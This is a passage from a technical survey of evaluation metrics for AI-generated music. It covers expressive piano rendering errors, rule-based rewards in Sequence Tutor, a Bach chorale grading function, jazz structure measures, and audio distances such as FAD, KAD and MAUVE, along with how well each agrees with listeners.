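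Yang and Lerch's comparison of their statistics with listeners' opinions was inconclusive. In an earlier test, listeners had found MidiNet's melodies about as realistic and pleasing as those of Google's Lookback RNN, and slightly more interesting. MidiNet's melodies had a wider average range (19.6 semitones against 12.7), which might explain why listeners found them more interesting. But Lookback RNN's melodies differed more from one another, which Yang and Lerch thought somewhat inconsistent with the listeners' opinions.

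### Tempo, timing and loudness

A score leaves much of the timing and loudness to the player. Performance-rendering systems take a score and supply these, mostly for piano. *Learning to Predict Performance-induced Emotion Differences in Classical Piano Music* (2026) uses a standard description with four numbers for each note:

- Beat period is the time one beat lasts, so it is the inverse of tempo.
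- Timing is how far a note falls from the average onset of all the notes written at the same moment. If the three notes of a chord start at 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 seconds, the first is 20 milliseconds early and the last 20 milliseconds late.
- Velocity is how hard the player strikes the key, from 0 to 127 in MIDI.
- Articulation is how long the note lasts compared with its written length.

Together with the score, these four sequences are enough to reconstruct every note of the performance.

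MIDI velocity only approximates loudness. In *RenCon 2025*, an account of a contest for rendering systems, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that velocity corresponds to no fixed sound level and that each instrument responds to it differently. At the contest's live final, the organisers adjusted the velocities by ear to suit the piano in the hall, but they still had to play one entry twice because the first playback was too quiet.

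### Why one recording is not the right answer

Because the score is fixed, researchers can match a generated performance to a human recording note by note and average the differences. The recording provides a reference that music generation otherwise lacks, but good pianists play the same score differently. Zeng, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Score Content and Performance Style for Joint Piano Rendering and Transcription*, compared seven human performances of one score. Pairs of pianists differed by an average of 11.62 velocity units per note, with individual pairs ranging from 9.02 to 15.82. A system that reproduced one of these pianists exactly would therefore have an average error of about 12 against the others.

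The same measure favours playing without expression. Suppose one pianist gets louder over four notes, with velocities of 50, 60, 70 and 80, while another gets softer, with 80, 70, 60 and 50. Their velocities differ by 20 units on average. A machine that plays all four notes at 65 differs from each pianist by an average of only 10, so it scores as a closer match to each pianist than the other pianist does.

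The full system in *Peransformer* (He, Zeng and Wang, 2025) learned partly from a second network trained to distinguish its output from human playing. When He, Zeng and Wang removed that network and trained only to minimise the error, the errors in duration and velocity fell. But the output varied less in tempo, articulation and loudness, and it resembled the plain score more than a human performance. He, Zeng and Wang describe such output as lying "in the middle" of the human performances without necessarily being a plausible performance itself.

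One remedy is to compare the output with several human recordings of the piece and keep the best match. This is fairer to unusual interpretations if one of the recorded pianists played in a similar way, but it still favors systems that stay close to an average performance. VirtuosoNet, an established rendering system, had a mean squared velocity error of 137, while human performances scored against other human performances had 169. The lower error can't mean that VirtuosoNet plays more like a human than the pianists do.

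### How well the statistics agree with listeners

Several recent piano studies report both kinds of result, which agree fairly well on large differences between systems but much less well on the details.

The clearest disagreement is in the study by Zeng and colleagues, who compared their system with VirtuosoNet and the diffusion model DExter and asked eleven trained musicians to rate the performances. The table covers only velocity and uses the version of their system that chooses a playing style from the score alone.

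| System | Variance (human: 179) | Kullback–Leibler divergence from human playing | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 200 | 1.83 | 14.68 |
| VirtuosoNet | 56 | 3.72 | 11.11 |
| DExter | 326 | 0.42 | 22.23 |

Each statistic has a different winner. VirtuosoNet has the lowest error, and its small variance suggests that it got there partly by playing safe. DExter has the lowest divergence, but listeners heard its loudness as unstable. They preferred the system of Zeng and colleagues to both, which fits only the variance. (A second version, which copied its style from the human reference recording, had a lower error than VirtuosoNet and the highest ratings of all.)

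DExter's result has the same problem as the shuffled scale, but with loudness instead of pitch. A divergence between overall distributions depends on how often each velocity occurs, not on which note receives it, so a program that assigned a pianist's velocities to the notes at random would get a perfect score.

*Pianist Transformer* (You, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of Kullback–Leibler, averaged over velocity, note duration, inter-onset interval and pedal. The model's average was 0.163, against 0.279 for the best rival, 0.659 for the plain score and 0.041 for one human pianist compared with others. The model also came first in a listening test with 39 people and six 15-second clips, receiving 32.7% of first-place votes against 30.8% for the human recordings.

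Further down the ranking, the statistics and the listeners disagree. In Baroque and Classical pieces, listeners sometimes rated the rival models as less human-like than the plain score, even though the plain score was statistically the furthest from human playing overall. Presumably a steady mechanical performance bothers people less than rubato in the wrong places. The statistics also put the winning model four times as far from human playing as humans are from each other, a gap that listeners didn't notice. This may reflect the test's unreliability as much as the model's quality. When You and colleagues played the same clip twice under different labels, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.13 to 0.38.

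The RenCon contest gave a similar result for tempo. In the live final, 48 audience members rated eight systems and a pianist playing a newly composed piece. The pianist averaged 4.40 out of 5, and the systems averaged between 1.79 and 3.62. Performances with a wider spread of velocities tended to get higher ratings, but the range of tempos was barely related to the ratings. Two systems that kept almost exactly to the written timing came third and fifth of the eight. However, the correlations come from a handful of performances of one piece, and DExter shows that more variation in loudness isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues also had to leave out the one system that produced audio directly, because automatic transcription gave unreliable timings.

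He et al. call their survey of 60 people "fairly consistent" with their error measures, but the two agreed on loudness and not on timing. VirtuosoNet and Peransformer had the lowest velocity errors of the systems, and listeners rated their dynamics close to the pianists'. VirtuosoNet's error in inter-onset intervals was about half that of the plain score, yet listeners found its timing about as expressive as the plain score's.

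*Expressive Robotic Pianist* (2026) reports agreement between a velocity metric and listeners' rankings. The velocities of an expressive robot performance differed from a human reference by 10.72 units, compared with 15.50 for a baseline robot, and all three groups of listeners, 125 people in total, ranked the expressive version higher. However, there were only two robot performances to rank, so a random ranking would agree with the listeners half the time.

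### Catching failures

The statistics are most useful for finding gross faults, which they can detect without closely matching listeners' taste. When He and colleagues examined two older rendering systems, they found that one had set every note to the maximum velocity in 8 of 20 test pieces, and the other had compressed a 459-second Beethoven sonata movement into 76 seconds. Counting velocities or measuring total duration reveals such errors across the whole output in seconds.

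These statistics can also reveal a lack of variety, which no single clip can show. Lerch and colleagues argue that a system's output should be as diverse as its training data in every relevant dimension. Both versions of MidiNet fell short of this in pitch range. Two training melodies differed by 4.7 semitones on average, but two melodies from the first version differed by only 1.8 and two from the second by 3.0. Yang and Lerch suggest using these intra-set distances to detect mode collapse, in which a model trained on varied music produces nearly the same piece every time.

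## Measures built from music theory, style and structure

Some metrics use built-in musical knowledge to check a piece against textbook rules, compare it with one composer's habits, or detect sections that return. This should bring them closer to what musicians listen for, but it also makes them depend on assumptions about the kind of music they evaluate.

### Textbook rules as a reward

An early attempt used rules of melody writing for training as well as evaluation. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with an LSTM that had learned from 30,000 MIDI songs. Its melodies were dull, with many rests and long runs of the same note. They continued its training with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each choice and adjusts to raise the total. The published code goes by the name RL Tuner. In its simplest form, the reward for adding note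 a to the melody so far, s, was

reward = log p(a | s) + r(a, s)/c

Here p is the probability the original LSTM assigns to the note, r is the number of points for following the rules, and c sets the balance between the two. The first term keeps the output close to real melodies.

Jaques and colleagues drew the rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. A melody gained points if it

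- stayed in key and began on the tonic, the key's home note
- resolved its leaps, which usually means turning back after a large jump
- had a single highest note and a single lowest note
- moved by harmonious intervals
- contained a short motif and repeated it.

It lost points for repeating one note too often, or for correlating with itself one, two or three beats later. Three variants of the method, called Q, Ψ and G, combined the rules with the original probabilities in different ways. Each model then generated 100,000 melodies:

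| | Original LSTM | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Resolved leaps | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

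The original model kept to the key best, presumably because repeating one note leaves few chances to go out of key. The improvements also depended on how many points each rule carried. Excessive repetition, which carried a penalty of 100 points each time, disappeared, but melodies with a single highest note, which earned only 3 points, became rarer.

Jaques and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of two melodies they preferred. Over 192 ratings, all three variants beat the original LSTM, and Q and Ψ also beat G. Listeners preferred G to the original even though G did worse on four of the six rules in the table and more than a quarter of its notes were out of key. Like the other two variants, G had fewer repeated notes and more motifs than the original. The study therefore supports reducing repeated notes, the LSTM's worst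 fault, but gives little evidence about whether listeners care about the other rules.

Jaques and colleagues did not claim that the rules were complete, or even necessary for good music. When they trained a model on the rules alone, the original LSTM gave the new model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what it would give to notes picked at random from the 38 options. In a second experiment in the same paper, on designing drug molecules, a model exploited the list of rules by producing the one-letter molecule "N" again and again, which scored well, so the researchers had to add a penalty for short answers.

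### Grading chorales against Bach

A metric for a single style can use the composer's actual practice instead of a textbook. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bach or Mock?*, built a grading function for four-part chorales in the style of J. S. Bach. It describes each chorale by nine distributions:

- pitches, as positions in the scale
- note lengths
- melodic intervals, separately for soprano, alto, tenor and bass
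- chord types, such as major or minor
- parallel fifths and octaves
- the lengths of repeated sequences.

The function compares each distribution with the corresponding one for Bach's chorales, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where moving part of a histogram costs its share times the distance moved. Suppose a chorale matches Bach's note lengths except that 10% of its notes are half notes where Bach would have quarter notes. Each of those notes is one quarter note too long, so the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The grade is a weighted sum over the features, and lower is better:

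grade = Σ weight × distance from Bach

Every weight is 1 except the one for parallels. Two voices move in parallel fifths if they are a fifth apart and both move to notes that are again a fifth apart. Textbooks on this style forbid this because the voices stop sounding independent. Fang and colleagues set the weight to the chorale's rate of such errors per note divided by Bach's own rate, which is above zero because he occasionally broke the rule. A chorale with three times Bach's error rate therefore gets triple the penalty.

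Bach's chorales had a median grade of 4.91, compared with 8.94 for chorales generated by a Transformer trained on 351 of Bach's. The Transformer matched Bach's note lengths almost perfectly (a median distance of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Bach's own chorales), but its median distance for parallels was 2.16, compared with 0 for Bach. The grading function can also identify faults in a single piece. In one chorale graded 26.0, it detected six parallels and an alto line that stayed on the same E for most of three bars.

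Thirty-six participants heard three pairs of chorales, one by Bach and one by the model, and picked the one they thought was by Bach. The chorale with the better grade was Bach's 92.6% of the time, while the experts were right 86.7% of the time. But there were only five experts, so their score is 13 correct answers out of 15, and one more would have put them ahead at 93.3%. The Bach chorales in the test had probably also helped to define the function's standard for Bach's style, which would give it an advantage. The test measured how well Bach's chorales could be identified rather than how good the music was, and the function would give a poor grade to a beautiful chorale with unusual harmony.

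### What the jazz model lacked

In *The Jazz Transformer on the Front Line*, Wu and Yang (2020) tested their model, which composed jazz melodies with chords after training on solos from the Weimar Jazz Database. Fifty-nine people each heard two of its pieces and two human ones, all a minute long, and rated them from 1 to 5 for overall quality, memorability, structure and richness. The human pieces scored higher on all four, and Wu and Yang then looked for measurements that would explain why.

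They computed pitch-class entropy over one bar or four bars at a time instead of over the whole piece.

Grooving similarity compares the rhythms of two bars. Wu and Yang divided each bar into 64 positions and marked those where a note starts. The similarity is the share of positions on which the two bars agree, averaged over all pairs of bars in the piece:

grooving similarity = 1 − (positions that differ)/64

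Chord progression irregularity is the percentage of distinct runs among all runs of three successive chords in a song. If a song plays the same four chords in the same order eight times, it has 30 runs of three but only four distinct ones, so its irregularity is 13%.

The structureness indicator measures repetition using a self-similarity matrix, a grid in which row i, column j holds the similarity between short frames i and j of the piece. If a chorus at 0:30 returns at 1:30, a diagonal stripe of high similarity starts where the row for second 30 meets the column for second 90. An algorithm uses these stripes to give every possible segment a fitness from 0 to 1, which is high if the segment recurs and its repeats account for much of the piece. The indicator is the highest fitness among segments in a given range of lengths. Wu and Yang used ranges of 3 to 8 seconds, 8 to 15 seconds, and 15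 seconds or more.

The training data for one model contained only notes and chords, while the data for another also included phrase and section markers. The listening test included only the second model.

| | Without markers | With markers | Human solos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-class entropy, one bar | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.94 |
| Pitch-class entropy, four bars | 3.05 | 2.91 | 2.87 |
| Grooving similarity | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
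| Chord progression irregularity | 77.6% | 72.6% | 40.4% |
| Structureness, 3–8 seconds | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Structureness, 8–15 seconds | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Structureness, 15 seconds or more | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

The last three rows are the most informative. Human solos repeat themselves about equally at every timescale, while the models' solos contain some short repeats and very few long ones. The markers helped with short repeats but not with long ones. The entropies suggest something similar on a smaller scale. Over four bars, the second model used pitches almost as selectively as people do, but within a single bar its choices were more scattered than theirs.

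Some of the other gaps are harder to interpret. Grooving similarity counts two bars as agreeing wherever both are empty, and most of the 64 positions in a bar are empty. Two bars of four notes each with no onset in common therefore score 1 − 8/64 = 0.875, slightly above the human average, so a model could raise its score by playing fewer notes. Chord progression irregularity depends on length. A chord pattern in which no run of three chords recurs scores 100% when played once, but about 50% when played twice. Wu and Yang compared 32-bar generated pieces, which last 64 seconds at 120 beats per minute, with human solos averaging about 100 seconds. If the solos repeated their chord patterns more often, part of the gap comes from the difference in length.

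Wu and Yang left the correlation between their measures and listeners' ratings to future work. One comparison suggests that the correlation is weak. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the model's best piece only 0.4 points lower for structure than a human piece of the same duration (3.14 against 3.54). Yet the model's piece had almost no repeats longer than 10 seconds, while the human piece had repeats well into the 20 to 30 second range. Perhaps listeners to a one-minute excerpt judge structure mostly by phrasing.

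### Newer measures of structure

Researchers still use self-similarity matrices, though often only as pictures. *MusicLayout* (2026) shows matrices for generated and real music side by side as evidence that sections return, but explicitly does not turn them into a score for ranking models.

*F-StrIPE* (2025) scores a generated piece by averaging the absolute differences between the cells of its matrix and those of a target piece's matrix. Transposing a piece to a new key changes its notes but not its matrix, so this distance compares form and not content. But the measure needs a target, and it gives a worse score to a piece with the form ABAB if the target is AABA, even though ABAB is also a good form.

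Other scores need no target piece. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) counts how many times, on average, a musical idea returns in sections of at least four bars. A model that writes good bars but no sections scores close to 0. *BEAT* (2026) uses a unique beat ratio, the share of beats so far that contain something new. A piece that loops a phrase of 16 different beats has a ratio of 1 at the end of the first pass and 0.25 after the fourth. Very high and very low ratios are both undesirable, so *BEAT* compares how the ratio changes over a piece with how it changes in human piano music. One rival model's ratio stayed between 0.88 and 0.99, so it hardly repeated anything. However, a theme that returns with one changed note per beat counts as entirely new, and shuffling all the beats of a piece leaves its final ratio unchanged.

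A loop would score best on a measure of repetition alone. *Yin-Yang* (2025) therefore uses one score for how far later phrases derive from the opening motif and another for diversity. It also included a listening study with questions about smooth development and unwanted repetition. *RPPNet* (2026) reports a structural error score but acknowledges growing evidence that such metrics do not reflect how listeners perceive music. It also had 15 paid listeners rate the structure of its melodies.

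*MusicWeaver* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) provides some recent evidence of agreement with listeners. Its Structure Coherence Score combines five sub-scores computed from the audio. Twenty people with experience in music production or music analysis rated generated and edited clips, and the score correlated most strongly with their ratings of structure. This is encouraging, though the panel was small. The same researchers designed a generator that plans its sections in advance, and it came first on their score. But they fixed the score's definition before the evaluation, which rules out adjusting it afterwards to favour their system.

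The scores also fell as pieces got longer. ACE-Step, an open song generator, dropped from 80.3 for one-minute pieces to 70.2 for three-minute ones, and *MusicWeaver* dropped from 84.1 to 80.8. This would be expected if the systems lose coherence over time, but FAD also got worse with length, so the longer pieces may have been worse in general.

Structure and harmony are easier to score in music editing because the result can be compared with the original. *Evaluating Music Context Preservation* (2025) separately measures how well an edit preserves each musical facet of the original. Eleven listeners answered four comparison questions per facet, and their choices agreed reasonably well with the metrics for most facets.

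Long-range form in music generated from scratch still has no accepted metric. Lerch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet proposed specific metrics for form and repetition, but this overlooks the structureness indicator, proposed in 2020. The problem now seems to be more that almost every paper introduces its own metric than that too few have been proposed. As of October 2026, Modrzejewski and colleagues still describe developers as inspecting self-similarity matrices by eye, with models trained on experts' ratings as the main alternative.

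### Laws for all music

A measure that worked for every style would remove the need for separate ones for Bach, jazz and so on. One candidate is based on Zipf's law, which holds that how often a symbol occurs is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common pitch in a piece occurs 120 times, the second most common should occur about 60 times, the third 40 and the fourth 30. Lerch and colleagues report evidence that pitch, loudness and other properties of music often follow such distributions, and that researchers have used them successfully to predict how pleasant people find a piece. They add that appreciation covers a wider range of emotional and intellectual responses than pleasantness does.

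Like other note counts, Zipf's law for pitches does not depend on their order, so randomly ordered notes can follow it perfectly. Human composers have already taken care of the order, so the law may help to explain why some of their compositions are more pleasant than others. It may still be a poor test of machine-generated music, where good order can't be assumed.

Measures can also be based on consonance. Two notes sound consonant if their frequencies form a simple ratio, such as 3:2 for a fifth. Going up by fifths from C passes through all twelve pitch classes before returning to C, and this circle of fifths puts closely related keys next to each other. C major and G major, for example, share six of their seven notes. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework by Dervakos and colleagues that uses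 the circle to define four heuristic scores. More than 1,000 people rated how much they liked the music and how interesting it was, and judged whether a human had composed it. The results were very similar to the scores.

This group of listeners is much larger than those in the studies above, but the result doesn't show that they responded to consonance. Lerch and colleagues list the four properties as the number of notes sounding together, the number of pitch classes per bar, and the total numbers of pitches and pitch classes, which are all close to plain note counts. More consonance also can't always be better, because a piece made only of octaves and fifths would have no tension to resolve.

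### Closer to music, narrower in style

The measures closest to a musician's judgement apply to the narrowest range of music. The chorale function can identify the exact bar where two voices go wrong, but it would give most rock guitar riffs a terrible grade because guitarists slide power chords, which are fifths, up and down in parallel. Human jazz has a chord progression irregularity of 40%, but a score of 13% would not make a pop song with a four-chord loop defective. *SyncTrack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures rhythmic stability by how little the time between beats varies. This suits a drum and bass track, but a pianist who stretches the beat for expression would score worse than a metronome.

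In each case a musician has broken the rule on purpose, and the metric scores that the same way as a mistake. Xiong and colleagues conclude that metrics should be specific to a genre, giving more weight to harmonic complexity in classical music and to catchiness in pop. In *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, Kader and Karmaker (2025) find that checks of chords, rhythm and scales are not standardised even within symbolic music, and that measures of single features are far from enough to quantify overall quality.

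Genre-specific metrics would suit a system that writes only chorales, but a text-to-music system has to respond to any prompt. Its developers would need a separate measure for every style and a way to decide which one applies when a prompt combines styles, such as a Bach chorale played by a metal band.

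## Distances between collections of recordings

Developers usually compare the embeddings of a system's output with those of a large collection of human-made recordings, called the reference set, so that they do not need a separate measure for every style. This method does not require explicit rules of harmony or form, but the result depends on what the encoder captures and on the music in the reference set.

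### How FAD works

The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) takes four steps:

1. Cut every clip into short windows. VGGish, the original encoder, uses windows of 0.96 seconds.
2. Run each window through the encoder. VGGish produces 128 numbers per window.
3. For each collection, compute the mean μ of the embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each number and how every two numbers vary together.
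4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the two collections.

FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for the reference set, g for the generated music, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If each embedding were a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula would shrink to

FAD = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

A lower distance is better. For example, if human clips have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated clips have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the distance between them is (3 − 2)² + (1.5 − 1)² = 1.25.

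FAD does not depend on the order of the windows. With VGGish, cutting every generated song at the window boundaries and shuffling the pieces would leave FAD exactly the same. FAD therefore cannot measure long-range structure.

Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, designed FAD to judge music enhancement, in which a program cleans up a damaged recording, rather than generated music. The usual metrics for enhancement, such as the signal-to-distortion ratio, compare the result with the clean original. FAD needs only a collection of good recordings, which don't have to include the original. Kilgour and colleagues tested it by adding many kinds of artificial distortion to music and collecting 69,300 comparisons from listeners. FAD's correlation with the listeners' judgements was 0.52, against 0.39 for the signal-to-distortion ratio. This correlation is moderate,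 and because the test only covered damage to music that people had composed and performed properly, it could not show whether FAD distinguishes a good tune from a bad one.

### Different music at a distance of zero

FAD treats each set of embeddings as a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud that its mean and covariance describe completely. Real collections need not have that shape. Suppose an embedding is one number that runs from slow ballads to fast dance music, and the reference set is half ballads at −1 and half dance tracks at +1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A generator whose output follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has the same mean and the same variance, so

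FAD = (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0

The generator gets a perfect score even though 38% of its clips lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where the reference set has no music. It makes mostly mid-tempo tracks, unlike any in the reference set.

Averaging can also hide rare faults. If 1% of a system's clips are the same broken clip, the mean moves only 1% of the way towards it, and squaring reduces that to a ten-thousandth of the squared distance. Jeong (2026), in *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics*, tested this by replacing part of a collection of everyday sounds with copies of one extreme embedding. With one encoder, when the copies made up 5% or less of the collection, FAD reacted about a tenth as strongly as a distance that matches individual clips. Jeong's alternative metric uses such a matching, which also gives each generated clip a score that helps to find the broken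 ones.

### The choice of encoder

FAD is really a family of metrics, because any encoder can replace VGGish. These are some that Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, compared:

| Encoder | What it learned to do | Highest frequency in its input | Numbers per embedding | Audio per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | Label sounds | 8 kHz | 128 | 0.96 s |
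| CLAP (Microsoft) | Match audio with descriptions | 22 kHz | 1,024 | 7 s |
| CLAP (LAION) | Match audio with descriptions | 24 kHz | 512 | 10 s |
| MERT | Fill in hidden stretches of music | 12 kHz | 768 | 5 s |
| EnCodec, 48 kHz version | Compress and restore audio | 24 kHz | 128 | 1 s |

VGGish receives no sound above 8 kHz, so a FAD based on it cannot detect when a decoder loses the highest frequencies. When Gui and colleagues deliberately damaged 100 songs, the EnCodec embeddings were most sensitive to distortion and the removal of high frequencies, which makes sense because EnCodec is trained to reproduce sound.

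Gui and colleagues also computed FAD for single songs, using the mean and covariance of each song's own windows. With VGGish and a common reference set, four of the five clips with the worst scores were bagpipe music. A later classifier recognised bagpipes better than any other of the 527 labels in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. An encoder trained on such labels may give very recognisable sounds extreme embeddings, in which case bagpipes score badly because they are distinctive.

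VGGish is still in use. *AudioGAR* (October 2026), an audio-generation paper, reports FAD computed with VGGish and a second Fréchet distance computed with PANNs, another encoder trained to label sounds.

Evaluations that use the same encoder can still treat long clips differently. The programs released by Gui and colleagues, and those released for a later metric, KAD, count each window as a separate point. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) combines the windows into one embedding per clip, because separate points gave noticeably worse results in early trials. Papers often leave this detail out.

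### The choice of reference set

A small distance is a good sign only if the reference set is good. The usual choice has been MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips with descriptions by musicians. Gui and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract mentions of recording quality from the descriptions. It found 39% of the clips described as low quality and 1% as high, with no mention of quality for most of the rest. Some clips were music tutorials rather than music. The distance between this reference set and the output of a generator with clean sound could therefore grow as the generator improved.

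Gui and colleagues proposed two replacement reference sets. FMA-Pop has 4,230 songs, drawn from the most popular in each of 163 genres of the Free Music Archive. MusCC has 289 professionally mixed songs. The choice of reference music affects which clips score best. With one of the CLAP encoders and MusCC as the reference, the five best-scoring MusicCaps clips were all pop or rock. With FMA-Pop, the top five also included jazz and Latin music.

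The choice of reference set can even determine whether FAD agrees or disagrees with listeners. In *InvFlowFD*, Ziv, Pogoda and Adi (2026) filtered fragments of human recordings and pasted them back in to imitate the local glitches of generated music, then asked listeners which versions sounded cleaner. With the sign flipped so that 1 would be perfect agreement, FAD's correlation with the listeners' ranking of damage levels was 0.43 when the reference was MusicCaps and −0.87 when it was FMA-Pop, using the same encoder and clips. Each correlation rests on only six points, one for each level of damage.

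### The number of clips

FAD comes out too high when there are few clips, even if nothing is wrong with them. If two samples of n numbers each come from the same normal distribution with variance 1, the true distance is zero, but the sample means differ by chance, and their squared difference averages 2/n. The squared difference between the standard deviations adds about 1/n, so the expected FAD is about 3/n, or 0.03 when n is 100.

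With more dimensions, the problem grows quickly, because there are many more covariances to estimate. For d independent numbers per embedding, the same reasoning gives roughly

expected FAD = 2d/n + (d² + d)/(2n)

If each embedding has 128 numbers, as in VGGish, two samples of 1,000 embeddings would be about 8.5 apart, and two samples of 10,000 about 0.85. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated and have different variances, so the bias will differ, but it also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

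Gui and colleagues use this pattern to correct the score. They draw random subsets of several sizes from the generated music, compute FAD for each, and fit a straight line against 1/n. The line's value at 1/n = 0 estimates the score for infinitely many clips, written FAD∞. For instance, if 1,000 embeddings give 5.6 and 2,000 give 5.3, doubling the number has removed half of the bias, which is 0.3. Subtracting the remaining 0.3 gives an FAD∞ of 5.0.

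Using the same number of clips for every system is not enough for a fair comparison, because the bias depends on the system as well as the encoder. A system whose score improves faster as clips are added could come second at 1,000 clips and first at 10,000. Papers introducing the early text-to-music systems, including MusicGen, typically did not give the number of clips.

### KAD

The Kernel Audio Distance does without the Gaussian assumption. Chung, Eu and colleagues (2025), in *KAD*, compare clips in pairs, using a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

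k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

KAD = 100 × [average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)]

The averages run over pairs of different reference clips (x, x′), pairs of different generated clips (y, y′), and all pairs of one reference clip and one generated clip. If the two collections have the same distribution, clips are as similar across the collections as within them, so the expected result is zero. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but it varies by chance and can be slightly negative.

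KAD depends heavily on the bandwidth σ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Chung and colleagues set σ to the median distance between reference clips. In the example with ballads at −1 and dance tracks at +1, slightly more than half of the pairs are 2 apart, so σ is 2. The mid-tempo generator then gets a KAD of 0.11, which is above zero but lower than the 0.12 for a generator that reproduces the reference set with every clip moved by 0.1. With σ at 0.5, the values are 23.4 and 2.0, because the narrower bandwidth makes the missing ballads and dance tracks count for far more than the small shift.

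Something similar happens with real embeddings. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, drew two samples of 780 pieces from the same collection, altered the embeddings of one, and tested whether KAD could distinguish them at the 5% significance level. They did this 20 times for each kind of change. With the default bandwidth, KAD detected both a small shift of the mean and a contraction of the same size, which pulled all the embeddings towards the mean, every time.

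KAD mostly missed rotations, which keep the mean and the total spread but change which properties vary together. For example, a generator might produce as many fast pieces and as many loud pieces as people do, but make the slow ones loud. In the music and audio collections, KAD detected the rotation in only 1 to 4 of the 20 runs. Setting σ² to 0.05 times the median squared distance raised that to all 20. (The toy example's σ of 0.5 is close to this setting, with σ² at 0.0625 times the median squared distance.) None of the methods tested reliably detected the loss of half of one cluster of pieces when the loss barely moved the mean, so a generator could neglect a style without being detected.

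Chung and colleagues also stress that KAD can be more than 40 times faster than FAD on a graphics card with large embeddings. But the slowest FAD calculation they timed took about two seconds, which hardly matters after generating thousands of clips. They compared both metrics with listeners' quality ratings of nine systems that make sound effects for film. With each metric using its best encoder, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 for KAD and 0.80 for FAD. Encoders trained on music did worse in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about which combination of metric and encoder suits music.

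### MAD

The MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which Huang and colleagues introduced, adapts a measure called MAUVE that researchers developed for generated text. It sorts the embeddings of both collections into clusters and compares how full the clusters are. With p for the shares of reference clips in each cluster and q for the shares of generated clips, MAUVE mixes the two in every proportion λ from 0 to 1:

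r = λp + (1 − λ)q

For each λ, it measures how far p and q are from the mixture, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), and plots the point

(exp(−c KL(q‖r)), exp(−c KL(p‖r)))

where c is a fixed constant. Comparing with a mixture avoids the infinite divergence that would otherwise arise when one collection leaves a cluster empty. The area under the resulting curve is the MAUVE score, which is 1 if the clusters are equally full in both collections, and

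MAD = −ln(MAUVE)

so that 0 is best, as with FAD.

If three clusters divide the toy example at −0.5 and 0.5, they contain 50%, 0% and 50% of the reference clips and 31%, 38% and 31% of the generated clips, so MAD would be above zero. With two clusters divided at 0, each would contain half of both collections, and MAD would be zero because it doesn't measure differences within a cluster.

Huang and colleagues compute MAD on MERT embeddings, with FMA-Pop as the default reference set.

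### Eleven levels of damage

To compare these distances, Huang and colleagues made collections of music that got worse in known steps. Each series had eleven levels, usually with 5,000 clips of 30 seconds per level:

- **Fidelity.** They added white noise of increasing strength to the songs in FMA-Pop.
- **Musicality.** They took MIDI files and altered up to half of the notes, moving each altered note by up to six semitones in pitch and 0.2 seconds in time. A synthesiser then played the result, so the sound stayed clean.
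- **Context.** They had the small version of MusicGen generate music in blocks of 15 seconds down to one second, with access only to the block before.
- **Diversity.** They gave MusicGen 2,500 different prompts, then fewer and fewer, until one prompt produced all the clips.

A good metric should rank the eleven collections in order of damage. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each metric's ranking and the true order, averaged over six encoders. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is the kernel distance that KAD is based on, and recall measures how much of the reference set has generated clips nearby.

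| | Fidelity | Musicality | Context | Diversity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAD | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| MMD | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MAUVE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

FAD was good at ranking noise, the kind of damage its inventors had in mind, and also did well on context. On musicality, it ordered only 72% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the Gaussian with a kernel did not help.

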